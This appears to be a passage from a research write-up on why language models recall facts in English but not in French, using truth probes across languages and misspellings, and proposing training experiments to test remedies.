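The imaginary model could get the 25 facts right only in English for either of two reasons. It may have learned a fact only as an association between English words, so it has nothing to retrieve in French. Or it may have stored the fact in a usable form but fail to retrieve it when given the French name.

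*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. It tested whether models could translate the names of the people, places and things in each fact, and found that success at this was strongly correlated with consistency. Two methods, SubSub and SubInj, substantially improved factual accuracy and consistency without any training by putting the English name of the subject into prompts in other languages. If a model answers a French question about "Allemagne" correctly only once "Germany" is in the prompt, it must already have had the fact.

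Including the English name changes only the prompt, so the model will still fail when given the French name alone. If the model can't recall a fact even with the English name, it more likely lacks that fact in a form it can use in French. Aligning languages can't supply a fact that the model never learned in any of them.

Truth probes can help make the same distinction for true and false statements. The table assumes a model in which true and false English statements are easy to separate.

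| English-trained probe on French | French-trained probe on French | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | the languages share a truth direction |
| fails | works | truth is readable in French, but along another direction |
| fails | fails | the facts are missing, or their truth is not readable at that layer and token |

The existing evidence is mixed. Haller and colleagues found that AUROC fell on French and Spanish text even with retrained probes, which suggests the last row. But Bürger and colleagues' English-trained classifier worked nearly as well on German, which suggests the first row. The two studies used closely related Llama models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference. Machine translation errors, or a probe layer chosen on the original English, may explain part of the fall.

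### Testing the remedies with truth probes

Haller and colleagues measured separability on misspelled and translated text but did not test a remedy. Other spelling experiments instead measured translation quality, task accuracy, output probabilities or the distance between hidden states. Other work on languages measured factual recall and consistency.

For spelling, researchers could continue training three copies of one model on the same text, leaving the text unchanged for the first, splitting tokens at random for the second, and adding typos for the third. They would then retrain a probe on misspelled statements at every layer of each copy and test it on new topics and kinds of typo. They would need to leave out typos that turn one real name into another. If the copy trained on typos had a higher AUROC on misspelled statements than the copy trained on clean text, and did no worse on correct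 spelling, its truth representation would have become more robust. Correcting the misspelled statements with a spell-checker before giving them to the clean-text copy would show whether the extra training was worth it.

For translation, the researchers would train some copies on separate texts in each language and others on text that mixes the languages, keeping the facts and the amount of each language the same. Fluent speakers would check the test statements, and the researchers would group the facts by whether the original model could answer questions about them in both languages, only in English, or only with the English name in the prompt. They would then train an English probe and a separate probe for each other language, before and after the remedy. If only the English probe improved on French, the languages would have come to share a truth direction, whereas truth would have become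 easier to read in French if the French probe improved too.
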